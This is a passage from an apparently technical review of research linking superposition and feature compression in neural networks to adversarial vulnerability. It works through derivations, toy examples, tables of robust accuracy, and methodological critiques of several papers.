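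Three directions can fit in a plane at 120° to each other, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, called interference, and recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature's reading is half its actual strength. The arrangement works well only if features rarely occur together, a condition called sparsity.

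With five directions in the plane, each feature also causes a false reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. A ReLU alone does not remove these readings because they are positive, but the network can learn to subtract a small amount before applying it. Wide layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

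Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. When features were usually present, the networks represented the most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When features were sparse, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, despite the resulting interference.

Superposition gives an attacker an opening because it makes the restored value of the first feature depend on the whole input list. Without superposition, the weights on the inputs are $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$, but with it they are more like $(1, s, -s, s, \dots)$, where $s$ is small. With 100 features and $s = 0.2$, an ℓ2 change of length $\tau$ can move the first feature's restored value by $\tau\sqrt{1 + 99 \times 0.04} \approx 2.2\tau$ instead of $\tau$. Small effects add up in the same way that Goodfellow and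 colleagues described, except that here the weights on unrelated inputs exist only because the features share dimensions.

Elhage's team attacked their networks with perturbations that had a tenth of the average input's norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's norm. The team hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, since adversarial examples have good explanations that do not involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, restate the mechanism and add that nobody can directly adjust superposition in a real model.

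### A classifier with known features

Stevinson and colleagues designed a classification task in which they know every feature. The input is a list of numbers divided into $k$ groups of equal size, one per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. Each number is zero with a set probability and is otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

The main version of the network consists of only two matrices. The encoder $W_e$ compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, and the decoder takes the dot product of the result with a vector $w_c$ for each class $c$. In trained networks, the encoder maps all inputs of a class to roughly the same direction, and the decoder is roughly the encoder's transpose, so $w_c$ points in that direction too.

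With these inputs, unlike photographs, the researchers can also check the true class after an attack. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's prediction but not which group has the largest sum.

### The best attack, with a worked case

Suppose an attacker wants to move an input from class $a$ to class $b$. A change $\delta$ in the input raises the score of $b$ relative to that of $a$ by

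$$(w_b - w_a)^\top W_e\,\delta = \delta^\top g, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_b - w_a).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|g\|_2$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points along $g$. The best attack with an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)}{\|W_e^\top (w_b - w_a)\|_2}.$$

The attack changes each input in proportion to the dot product of the input's direction with $w_b - w_a$. An input orthogonal to both classes does not change, but under superposition, inputs unrelated to either class often have a nonzero dot product, so the attack changes them too.

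For a small case, take four classes with one input each and place their vectors in a plane at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4. The score of class 1 is then $x_1 - x_3$, and that of class 2 is $x_2 - x_4$. To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives a change proportional to $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$. With a budget of 0.12, each input moves by 0.06:

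| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original score | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.90 | −0.70 |
| Attacked input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Attacked score | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.78 | −0.82 |

The network now predicts class 2, although class 1 still has the largest input. Half of the shift came from the inputs for classes 3 and 4. In a network with four dimensions and no superposition, the scores would equal the inputs, and the best attack of the same length would narrow the gap of 0.20 by only 0.17. Any attack that closed the gap would also make class 2 the true class.

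The smallest ℓ2 change that makes the two scores equal is the gap divided by the length of $g$. With superposition, this is $0.20/2 = 0.10$, compared with $0.20/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$ without it.

Superposition does not always help the attacker. When three classes are placed at 120° to each other in the plane, each score is $1.5x_c$ minus half the sum of all the inputs. The subtraction is the same for every class, so the class with the largest input always scores highest and no adversarial example exists. Consistent with this, the paper's trained network with three classes in two dimensions was 100% accurate at every level of sparsity. In general, $k$ classes can be arranged in $k-1$ dimensions so that interference does not change their ranking. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, interference can change the ranking only if the layer has fewer than nine dimensions.

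### What happened in the artificial classifier

PGD found nearly the same attacks that the formula predicts. The average cosine similarity between the PGD attacks and the predicted ones, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes of the same length, it was about zero.

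Stevinson and colleagues conclude from this that PGD exploits interference. But the network is linear, so $g$ is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The derivation does not depend on superposition, so the formula still holds when there are as many dimensions as classes, and PGD should still match it. The high cosines confirm the algebra and show which inputs an attack will change, but testing whether superposition causes the vulnerability requires experiments that vary the amount of superposition.

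The team ran several such tests. In one, they forced one class's vector to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs. They also set $m = k$, which lets every class have its own direction, and report no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget. But a table in the 2026 version shows 92.0% robust accuracy at $m = k = 5$. Either some attacks succeeded, perhaps because the learned directions were not quite perpendicular, or the network misclassified a few inputs before any attack.

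The best evidence comes from keeping two dimensions and adding classes. These are the results from 2025 for independent inputs:

| Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.05 | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 94.9% | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 99.7–99.9% | 87.0% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 8 | 99.5–99.8% | 77.7% | 56.3% | 24.9% |

Robust accuracy falls steeply while clean accuracy barely changes, so a general decline in the network's performance does not explain the fall. An independent replication found the same decline in robust accuracy. With four classes, robust accuracy rises from 88.1% to 99.4% when the budget grows fivefold, which looks wrong. PGD probably overshot and changed the true class too, which does not count as a successful attack.

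Adding classes also adds inputs and more possible wrong labels for each input, which could reduce robustness for reasons other than compression. The high robust accuracy at $m = k$ suggests that this effect is small, at least for up to five classes.

### Why attacks transfer in the artificial classifier

The best attack depends only on the dot products between the vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

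In the four-class case, a second network might pair class 1 with class 4 and class 2 with class 3. On the attacked input from the table, its scores for classes 1 and 2 are 0.90 and 0.70, the same as before the attack, because the changes to inputs 3 and 4 cancel the changes to inputs 1 and 2. In the first network, the changes to inputs 3 and 4 produced half of the attack's effect.

Whether two networks learn the same arrangement of features depends on the training data. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to represent features that occur together at right angles to each other, and features that rarely occur together in opposite directions. When there are too few dimensions for this, features that occur together end up in similar directions or merge. Strongly correlated data should therefore allow fewer good arrangements.

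Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions on three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, each input of one class was tied to an input of a partner class. In the third and most constrained, the classes were arranged in a ring, so that neighbours tended to be active together. They measured the similarity of two networks' arrangements by correlating their tables of cosine similarities. Over 25 pairs of networks for each kind of data, the average similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.47 to 0.88 as the data became more constrained, and the share of attacks that transferred rose from 18% to 32% to 94%. In the 2026 version, the transfer rate ranges from 5% to 98%.

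The correlated data might also have put more inputs close to a boundary, which would help any attack transfer, but results from the four-class networks at a budget of 0.05 suggest that this was not the main reason. Their robust accuracy was 94.9% with independent data and 95.8% with fully correlated data, so they were about equally easy to attack, yet the share of attacks that transferred rose from 21.2% to 98.4%. Shared geometry is a convincing explanation of transfer, at least for this classifier.

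### A narrow layer added to a vision transformer

The first CIFAR-10 experiment, from the 2025 version, used a six-layer transformer with 4×4 patches and 512-dimensional tokens. Stevinson and colleagues trained it from scratch with five random seeds and reached 81% clean accuracy, well below the 93% or more that good training recipes reach without pretraining. They then froze the network, replaced its classification head with a bottleneck (a linear encoder down to $m$ dimensions followed by a linear decoder to the ten class scores), and trained the bottleneck for 30 epochs.

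Two consecutive linear maps are equivalent to a single matrix, so the bottleneck is an ordinary classification head whose matrix has rank at most $m$. This is no restriction at $m = 10$, but at $m = 2$ the ten class vectors must lie in one plane. The experiment therefore controls how tightly the classes are packed at the end of the network and does not change the features inside the transformer.

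The paper gives normalised robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack. Multiplying by clean accuracy recovers the raw figures:

| $m$ | Clean | Normalised, ε = 0.01 | Raw, ε = 0.01 | Lost to the attack | Normalised, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 61.7% | 33.3% | 20.7 points | 4.9% |
| 3 | 67% | 69.6% | 46.6% | 20.4 points | 6.7% |
| 5 | 76% | 77.0% | 58.5% | 17.5 points | 9.3% |
| 10 | 81% | 81.8% | 66.3% | 14.7 points | 10.5% |

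Raw robust accuracy is 33 points higher at $m = 10$ than at $m = 2$, but 27 of those points come from higher clean accuracy. Compression slightly increases the accuracy lost under attack, from about 15 points at $m = 10$ to about 21 at $m = 2$. At an attack budget of 0.05, all four networks misclassify nearly 90% or more of the images they had classified correctly.

Geometry does predict some extra loss. Ten class vectors spread evenly around a circle are 36° apart, so an activation that points along its class vector is 18° from the nearest boundary, compared with 45° if the vectors were at right angles. For activations of the same length, this reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.71 to 0.31 of that length.

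But the narrow head throws away information that the classifier needs. A head that performs badly for any reason may separate the classes by smaller gaps, even on images it gets right. The artificial classifier avoided this problem because its clean accuracy stayed near 100%. A useful control would be a ten-dimensional head trained to only 54% accuracy. If its normalised robust accuracy were also about 62%, the packing of the classes would not be needed to explain the result.

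The same problem affects the transfer results. At a budget of 0.05, 38.8% of attacks transferred between networks with different seeds at $m = 2$, and 25.4% did at $m = 10$. The class vectors also fell into similar arrangements across seeds, with cat and dog close together, though not when the team used a pretrained transformer. Shared geometry would produce both findings. However, a network with 54% clean accuracy misclassifies many images without any attack, and the paper's definition of transfer does not specify that the second network must have classified the image correctly before the attack. The transfer rates would need to be compared with the second network's error rate on the same unattacked images.

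Stevinson and colleagues also ran the attacked images through the original transformer, without the bottleneck. The scores moved similarly, but the answers did not change. They take this as evidence that the perturbations are not just artefacts of the added layer. The result is weak support for compression as the cause, because their attack stopped as soon as it fooled the compressed network. A perturbation just strong enough to cross a nearby decision boundary should usually fall short of a more distant one.

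### Problems with the attack figures

The ℓ2 results look like further support, because normalised robust accuracy is lower at small $m$ for every budget. At $m = 10$, it is 72.6% for a budget of 0.5, 54.9% for 1, 47.4% for 2 and 42.7% for 5.

The figures for perturbation budgets of 2 and 5 are not sound. The attack takes 100 steps of length 0.01, so it can move at most 1.0 from its starting point, and only if every step goes in the same direction. It therefore can't reach the edge of either budget if it starts from the original image. Starting from a random point can take it further, but the extra perturbation is mostly noise.

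The ℓ∞ results confirm that the ℓ2 attack fell short at a budget of 5. An ℓ∞ change of 0.05 has an ℓ2 length of at most $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$, so an ℓ2 budget of 5 includes every such change. The ℓ∞ attack left 10.5% normalised robust accuracy at $m = 10$, so the true ℓ2 figure on the same images and scale can be no higher than about 10.5%. The table lists 42.7%. The ℓ2 attack can reach budgets of 0.1 and 0.5, but it only barely reaches 1.

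In an appendix, the 2026 version reports raw robust accuracies of 11.5%, 12.9%, 13.4% and 13.8% for $m$ of 2, 3, 5 and 10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. If clean accuracy was about the same as in 2025, the normalised figures are roughly 21%, 19%, 18% and 17%. Normalised robust accuracy then no longer falls with compression and may even rise slightly. The rise does not show that compression helps, because dividing by clean accuracy tends to inflate the scores of weak classifiers. But without a fall, the claim that compression makes this transformer easier to attack loses its main support.

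The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, larger than 2/255, yet the 2025 networks kept 33% to 66% raw accuracy. A weaker attack, differently trained networks or a different budget scale could explain this. If the 2025 attack worked on images already normalised by their standard deviation, its 0.01 would be only about 0.6/255 in the original image, and 66% would be close to the 62.4% that Shao and colleagues measured for a ViT at 0.77/255. The decline reported in 2025 needs to be repeated with a strong attack and a clearly stated scale before it can count as strong evidence.

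### Comparing the shape of an attack in the image and in the bottleneck

The second experiment, in the 2026 version, tests whether attacks on image classifiers have the form that interference predicts. In the artificial classifier, each input belongs to one class, so the form of an attack is visible in the inputs. Because pixels don't belong to particular classes, the team instead compares two lists of ten numbers, each with one number per class.

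The input attack profile measures how strongly the perturbation aligns with the image change that would raise each class's score. The latent attack profile measures how strongly the resulting shift in the bottleneck aligns with each class's vector. The correlation between the two profiles was 0.89 at $m = 2$ and fell to 0.16 at $m = 10$. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* accordingly claims in its abstract that successful attacks on image classifiers have the predicted structure, and presents the mechanism as a complement to other explanations.

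The trouble is that the two profiles are closely related by construction. Let $J$ be the matrix that lists how fast each bottleneck value changes with each colour value, and let $\Delta h$ be the actual shift in the bottleneck. The score of class $c$ is $w_c^\top h$ plus a constant, so by the chain rule its gradient with respect to the image is $J^\top w_c$. Apart from any rescaling, the entries for class $c$ in the two profiles are

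$$\delta^\top J^\top w_c = w_c^\top (J\delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_c^\top \Delta h.$$

Both profiles are projections onto the same class vector. If the network were linear between the original image and the attacked one, $J\delta$ would equal $\Delta h$ and the profiles would agree perfectly at any width, with or without superposition. A correlation below 1 mainly reflects how nonlinear the network is over that range, along with any rescaling.

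The number of dimensions also affects the correlation between the profiles, because two vectors in a plane have few ways to differ. If the class vectors point evenly in all directions, this correlation equals the cosine of the angle between $J\delta$ and $\Delta h$. Suppose also that each of these two vectors points in a random direction towards the target class's side of the boundary, independently of the other. In a plane, such a unit vector has an average component of $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ along the direction to the target, so the average cosine between two of them is $0.64^2 \approx 0.41$. The average cosine falls to 0.25 in three dimensions, 0.14 in five and 0.07 in ten.

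The measured correlations are more than twice the baseline at both two and ten dimensions, which is unsurprising because the two vectors come from the same attack. But the baseline falls about sixfold between two and ten dimensions, and the measured correlation falls by a factor of 5.6, so much of the trend could come from the number of dimensions alone.

One control, which needs no new training, would pair each attack's input profile with the latent profile of a different image attacked between the same two classes. The mismatched pairs would show how much correlation the bottleneck's width and the two classes produce alone. A second control would separate the effect of width from that of superposition by training one five-dimensional bottleneck on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on all ten. Only the second has to represent more classes than it has dimensions, so if both gave the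 same correlation, superposition could not be the reason for it.

### Compression through weight decay

An added bottleneck is artificial, so Stevinson and colleagues also looked for compression that arises during training. They raised the weight decay of a network without a bottleneck, and the effective dimension of its representation fell from 29 to 6. Ten classes need nine dimensions to stay equally far apart, so with only six, some classes must be closer together than others. The correlation between the attack profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

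The lower number of dimensions explains less of this result than of the previous one. Ten class vectors span at most ten dimensions, so for the profiles the drop from 29 to 6 is effectively a drop from about ten to six, which would raise the random baseline only from 0.07 to about 0.12.

However, weight decay keeps the weights small as well as reducing dimensions. Smaller weights may make the network smoother, and in a smoother network $J\delta$ stays closer to $\Delta h$. The profiles would then agree better whether or not the classes interfere. Measuring the angle between $J\delta$ and $\Delta h$ at each level of weight decay would test this.

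The paper does not report robust accuracy for the networks trained with different weight decay. This is the most important missing result, because these networks avoid the crude loss of information that a two-dimensional head causes. If interference makes networks vulnerable, robust accuracy should fall as the effective dimension shrinks, at least among networks with similar clean accuracy. If it stayed level or rose, the high correlation would describe the attacks without explaining why they work.

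### The shape of an attack and the reason it succeeds

The gradient's direction determines an attack's shape, but whether the attack succeeds depends on the ratio of the score gap to the gradient's length. Two networks can have the same gradient, and so attacks of identical shape, while one tolerates ten times as much change because its score gaps are ten times as large. The profiles measure the shape but not the ratio.

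In the 2026 version, the correlation of the profiles falls from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten, while raw robust accuracy at 2/255 changes by 2.3 points. Attacks on the ten-dimensional network hardly show the supposed signature of interference, yet they succeed nearly as often as attacks on the two-dimensional network.

The 2025 version adds a case that supports the same point more strongly. Stevinson and colleagues trained a small network to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 plus 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 everywhere else. It learned to turn each number into sines and cosines at about seven frequencies and to combine these with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The representation has ample space, with 200 dimensions for about 28 features, and the features are at right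 angles to one another. The network answers every test sum correctly.

The network is still easy to attack. If the input entries may take values other than 0 and 1, PGD can change the network's answer for 0 + 0 with an ℓ2 change of 0.17. The perturbations it finds are made of waves at the frequencies the network learned. An attack built from such waves without using gradients needed an ℓ2 change of 0.22, compared with 0.97 for changing a single entry. No attack transferred to a network that had learned different frequencies.

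Certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the worst case, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 85% for changes of up to 0.005 per entry. Larger attacks still worked and used the same frequencies.

So superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in some networks but not necessary in general, as Stevinson and colleagues say themselves. In this case, there is no superposition, yet the attacks have a predictable shape that follows the network's internal representation, and they transfer only between networks that share that representation. This affects how to read their image experiments, because finding both properties in a vision transformer cannot establish that superposition is at work there.

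The team conjectures that the two mechanisms might still be connected, but has not tested this. If an early layer stores features in superposition, an attacker could use interference there to send slightly wrong values to a later layer whose features are at right angles. A delicate calculation like the one above might then fail.

They also acknowledge how much their models differ from ordinary networks. In the experiments, the features are the classes, and the researchers chose where to compress them. A working transformer has many unlabelled features that may interfere in every layer, and nobody has a list of them. The 2025 version includes a first attempt to find such features in a larger pretrained transformer with sparse autoencoders, but they describe it as exploratory. They add that the mechanism may not apply to every kind of attack. A patch attack, for example, may be unable to activate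 the combination of features that interference requires.

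## Checking the compression claim against other measurements

Stevinson and colleagues' experiments support the superposition account in an artificial classifier, but give it little support in transformers. Other researchers have since repeated the classifier experiments or measured compression in ordinary image networks. Most find that some kind of compression is associated with vulnerability, but they define compression differently. In one set of experiments, adversarial training increased the number of features a network used.

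### Repeating the artificial classifier

An independent replication in 2026 confirmed that, for the artificial classifier, PGD finds nearly the best possible attack, robust accuracy falls as superposition rises, and attacks transfer more often between networks with similar arrangements of features. The replication did not cover the image experiments.

The cosine similarity between PGD and the best attack was 1.00 at all three network sizes, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 originally. The original figures were probably lower because the attack used then stopped as soon as the prediction changed.

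The replication also added a better control by measuring only the random changes that fooled the network. Random changes overall have a cosine of about zero with the best attack, but most of them fail. The successful ones had an average cosine of 0.64 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.43 with 30 classes in 10, and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30. In a linear network, a change succeeds only if it moves far enough along the direction of the best attack, so every successful change has a positive cosine with it. This cosine is smaller in larger networks because random directions are closer to perpendicular when there are more inputs. If each class has one input, a random direction has a typical cosine magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ with any fixed direction for 6 classes, and $1/\sqrt{90} \approx 0.11$ for 90.

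The original cosine of 0.97 should therefore be compared with 0.64, not with zero. As the formula predicts, PGD also matched the best attack when there were as many dimensions as classes, although those attacks failed to change the prediction. Comparing pairs of classes gives better evidence for superposition, because the more two classes interfered, the more often attacks between them succeeded.

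These are the robust accuracies with five dimensions:

| Classes | Original paper | Original code, rerun | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.0% | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% |
| 15 | 59.0% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 33.5% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

The replication changed the ten-class result most, lowering measured robust accuracy from 87.2% to 70.5%. It started PGD from random points, took larger steps and used five restarts, settings that the original paper describes but its code omits. With the original code, the network appears slightly more robust with ten classes than with five. The stronger attack removes this anomaly, which strengthens the case for superposition in this classifier.

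With six classes in two dimensions, robust accuracy was 50.4% in the replication and 31.0% in the original. The replicators attribute the difference to having trained four times as long. The ratio of classes to dimensions does not determine robustness by itself, since it was the same in both.

### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested the link in both directions, using small autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues. Each one compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and restores them through a ReLU. The measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension,

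$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m},$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $m$ is the number of dimensions. A represented feature has a vector of length about 1, so the sum roughly counts the features. (The paper's formula divides by the number of features instead, but a value above 1 signals superposition only if the divisor is the number of dimensions.)

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 autoencoders on data of different sparsity. They attacked each one with a single gradient step a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues designed, the correlation was about 0.99.

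Some of that correlation follows from the algebra. Before the ReLU, the autoencoder multiplies its input by $W^\top W$, and the average factor by which this matrix stretches a perturbation, over the $m$ dimensions it uses, equals $\|W\|_F^2/m$. For example, three unit vectors at 120° in a plane give 1.5 features per dimension and stretch any perturbation in that plane 1.5 times. The measure of superposition is therefore also a measure of amplification. This helps to explain why packing more full-length vectors into the same dimensions makes a network easier to attack, but larger weights would raise the measure without any extra packing. The number of features is another confound, because a network that represents more features gives an attacker more of them to exploit, whether or not they overlap.

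Gorton and Lewis changed robustness by training new autoencoders on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. Features per dimension fell at a given sparsity, and in the one pair of networks they compared in detail, the robust network had about half the average interference. Yet the robust networks kept a very similar arrangement of features, and many were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Shortening the feature vectors without changing their directions would lower both features per dimension and interference, but the features would overlap just as much. The angles between the vectors don't depend on their lengths, so they would show whether the features had become less crowded.

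### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18

In real image networks, Gorton and Lewis had to estimate superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of published ResNet-18 networks, which had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large learned set. With 8, 16 or 32 active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

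Gorton and Lewis take the easier reconstruction of activations after adversarial training as a sign of less superposition, because crowded features should be harder to separate, and say they have no other hypothesis. Adversarial training may instead make a network discard detail, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap just as much. They standardised the activations, but this equalises only their average and spread, not the number of directions in which they vary. Reporting the effective dimension of each layer would test this alternative. They also list widths of 256 to 2,048 for the network's four stages, which match a ResNet-50 (a ResNet-18 has 64 to 512), so a replication would first need to establish which network they used.

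In the last stage, an average of 126 sparse autoencoder features were active on clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. The first published plot exaggerated these differences because of a bug, which was corrected in September 2025. Even the corrected 2.8-fold increase under PGD is hard to interpret, because any unusual image might activate extra features. Adding random noise of the same size to clean images would be a simple control.

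In ResNet-18, then, Gorton and Lewis tested the link in only one direction, from robustness to superposition.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders but reached a different conclusion. They add up how strongly each autoencoder feature activates over many images and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share $p_i$. The number of effective features $F$ and the measure of superposition ψ are then

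$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. Suppose four features have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy $H$ is 1.21, so $F$ is about 3.4. In a layer with two neurons, ψ is 1.7. If the four features were equally active, $F$ would be 4 and ψ would be 2.

$F$ is better understood as a count of features that gives little weight to rare or weak ones. Bereska and colleagues describe it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they call anything above $\psi = 1$ lossy compression. That isn't literally true, because three features with shares of 98%, 1% and 1% give $F \approx 1.1$ but need three perpendicular directions to avoid all interference. $F$ does work well as a weighted count. In 100 small autoencoders with known features, it had a correlation of 0.94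 with the value calculated directly from the weights. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not as an absolute count.

They then trained networks against PGD at several budgets and watched how $F$ changed. If vulnerability comes from superposition, adversarial training should reduce $F$ everywhere. Instead, the direction depended on how hard the task was for the network:

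- **Easy tasks or wide networks.** Effective features increased, up to twofold when there were only two classes.
- **Hard tasks or narrow networks.** Effective features decreased, by up to 60% with ten classes.

The robustness tests used fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the full-width ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the width, the deep layers showed no gain. None of the networks was a transformer, and the paper lists vision transformers as future work.

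These results contradict the simpler prediction that a robust network must have fewer features. They do not contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, although the abstract says they do. If $F$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per neuron, there is still room for every feature. Even when ψ exceeds 1, the features could interfere less harmfully than before, since $F$ does not depend on the angles between them.

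The attack budgets behind the CIFAR-10 result, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, also need checking. These values are common for ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. If they are also ℓ∞ budgets on the 0 to 1 scale for CIFAR-10, even the smallest is more than three times the usual 8/255, and a ResNet trained against 0.3 might barely classify at all. The main text reports feature counts but not the robust accuracies that would show whether the networks with more features were more robust.

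### Compressible weights

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study compression of weights instead of features. A layer has neuron compressibility if a few rows of its weight matrix, each belonging to one neuron, are much larger than the rest. It has spectral compressibility if a few of the matrix's singular values are much larger than the rest. Singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along perpendicular directions. Both properties let engineers save computation by deleting the small rows or the directions with small singular values.

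Compare two layers with four singular values each, 1, 1, 1, 1 in one and 2, 0, 0, 0 in the other. Their squares add up to 4 in both cases, so the weights have the same overall size. But the compressible layer doubles a perturbation that points in its one strong direction, while the other layer lengthens nothing. The paper turns this into a bound. Let the $k$ largest singular values hold a share $s$ of the total, and let the smallest of those $k$ be a fraction $r$ of the largest. For a layer of width $h$, the largest stretch satisfies

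$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{s}{r}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

Here $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. In the example it is 2 for both layers. The bound is 1 for the even layer, which is exact, and 4 for the compressible layer, which is twice the true value. A similar formula covers neuron compressibility and ℓ∞ attacks. Multiplying the bounds over all layers, with a correction for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up, gives a limit $\hat L$ on how much the whole network can amplify a perturbation. With two classes, the average loss under an attack of size δ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $\delta \hat L$ times the size of the final classifier's weights.

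An upper bound can rise without the network becoming easier to attack, so the argument depends largely on the experiments. In a network with two hidden layers, the bound correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in loss. When Barsbey and colleagues made a one-layer MNIST network more compressible while holding the overall size of its weights fixed, robust accuracy fell sharply and the attacks aligned more closely with the strongest directions.

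They found the same decline in ResNet-18 and, most relevant here, in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked these networks, which had no adversarial training, with APGD at a quarter of the usual budgets (2/255 in ℓ∞). For their first CIFAR-10 experiments, they plotted both raw and normalised robust accuracy to rule out lower clean accuracy as the cause. Adversarial training at the full budgets raised robust accuracy overall, but more compressible networks still did worse. The weakness also persisted when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted a new classification head for CIFAR-10.

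One experiment separated the effect of compressibility from that of weight size. Larger weights made a fully connected network easier to attack one image at a time. Greater compressibility also made it vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which a single perturbation fools the network on many images. This would be expected if compression creates a few directions in which the network is sensitive regardless of the image.

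These results may help interpret the weight decay experiment of Stevinson and colleagues, who reported how the effective dimension fell but not how robust the networks were. Barsbey and colleagues describe two opposing effects of an ordinary penalty on the weights. Smaller weights reduce sensitivity while greater concentration increases it, and the effect of concentration eventually dominates. Increasing weight decay could likewise make a network more robust at first and then less robust, so a comparison of only two settings could show robustness either rising or falling.

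The support is not fully independent, since Melih Barsbey and Tolga Birdal are authors of both papers. It also does not show that features interfere, because a layer with one dominant direction amplifies an attack along that direction even if the layer represents a single feature.

### Interference that helps

Superposition research usually treats interference as noise that a network has to suppress. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a team that includes all four authors of the 2025 superposition paper, show that it can also be useful. They trained autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Before the ReLU and a learned constant, the restored value of word $i$ is

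$$\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i^\top w_j)\, f_j,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. The sum is the interference. If words that often appear together have similar vectors, it adds evidence for the right answer. "December", for instance, helps to restore "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the autoencoder restored that word better with the surrounding words than from "Beatles" alone.

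Weight decay encourages this arrangement. An autoencoder that keeps 10,000 words apart by suppressing interference needs a vector of length about 1 for each word, so its squared weights sum to about 10,000. If it instead projects the data onto the data's 1,000 most important directions, the squared weights sum to 1,000.

The difference matters for robustness, although Prieto and colleagues ran no attacks. A projection never lengthens a perturbation, whereas 10,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions stretch it tenfold on average over those dimensions, before the ReLU. Two layers can therefore hold the same number of features in the same space but amplify an attack by very different amounts, so counting overlapping features is not enough to predict vulnerability.

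Helpful interference could still make a network vulnerable to attack. A network that uses "December" to recognise "Christmas" will sometimes detect "Christmas" when only "December" is present. The learned constant usually prevents this, but an attacker could add faint traces of many related words until their combined effect exceeded it. In an image, the related features might be patches of fur texture that usually appear with a cat. The attack would then use a real pattern in the data, as in the main rival explanation.

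### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples come from the data. Images contain patterns that people do not notice but that predict the class well, and small changes to an image can reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them.

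Their best-known experiment slightly perturbs each training image so that a network classifies it as another, randomly chosen class, and then labels the image with that class. A picture of a dog may now carry the label "cat". New networks trained on these images classify ordinary test images surprisingly well. The visible object is unrelated to the random label, so the networks must have learned from the perturbations. A second experiment used training images built to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some robustness.

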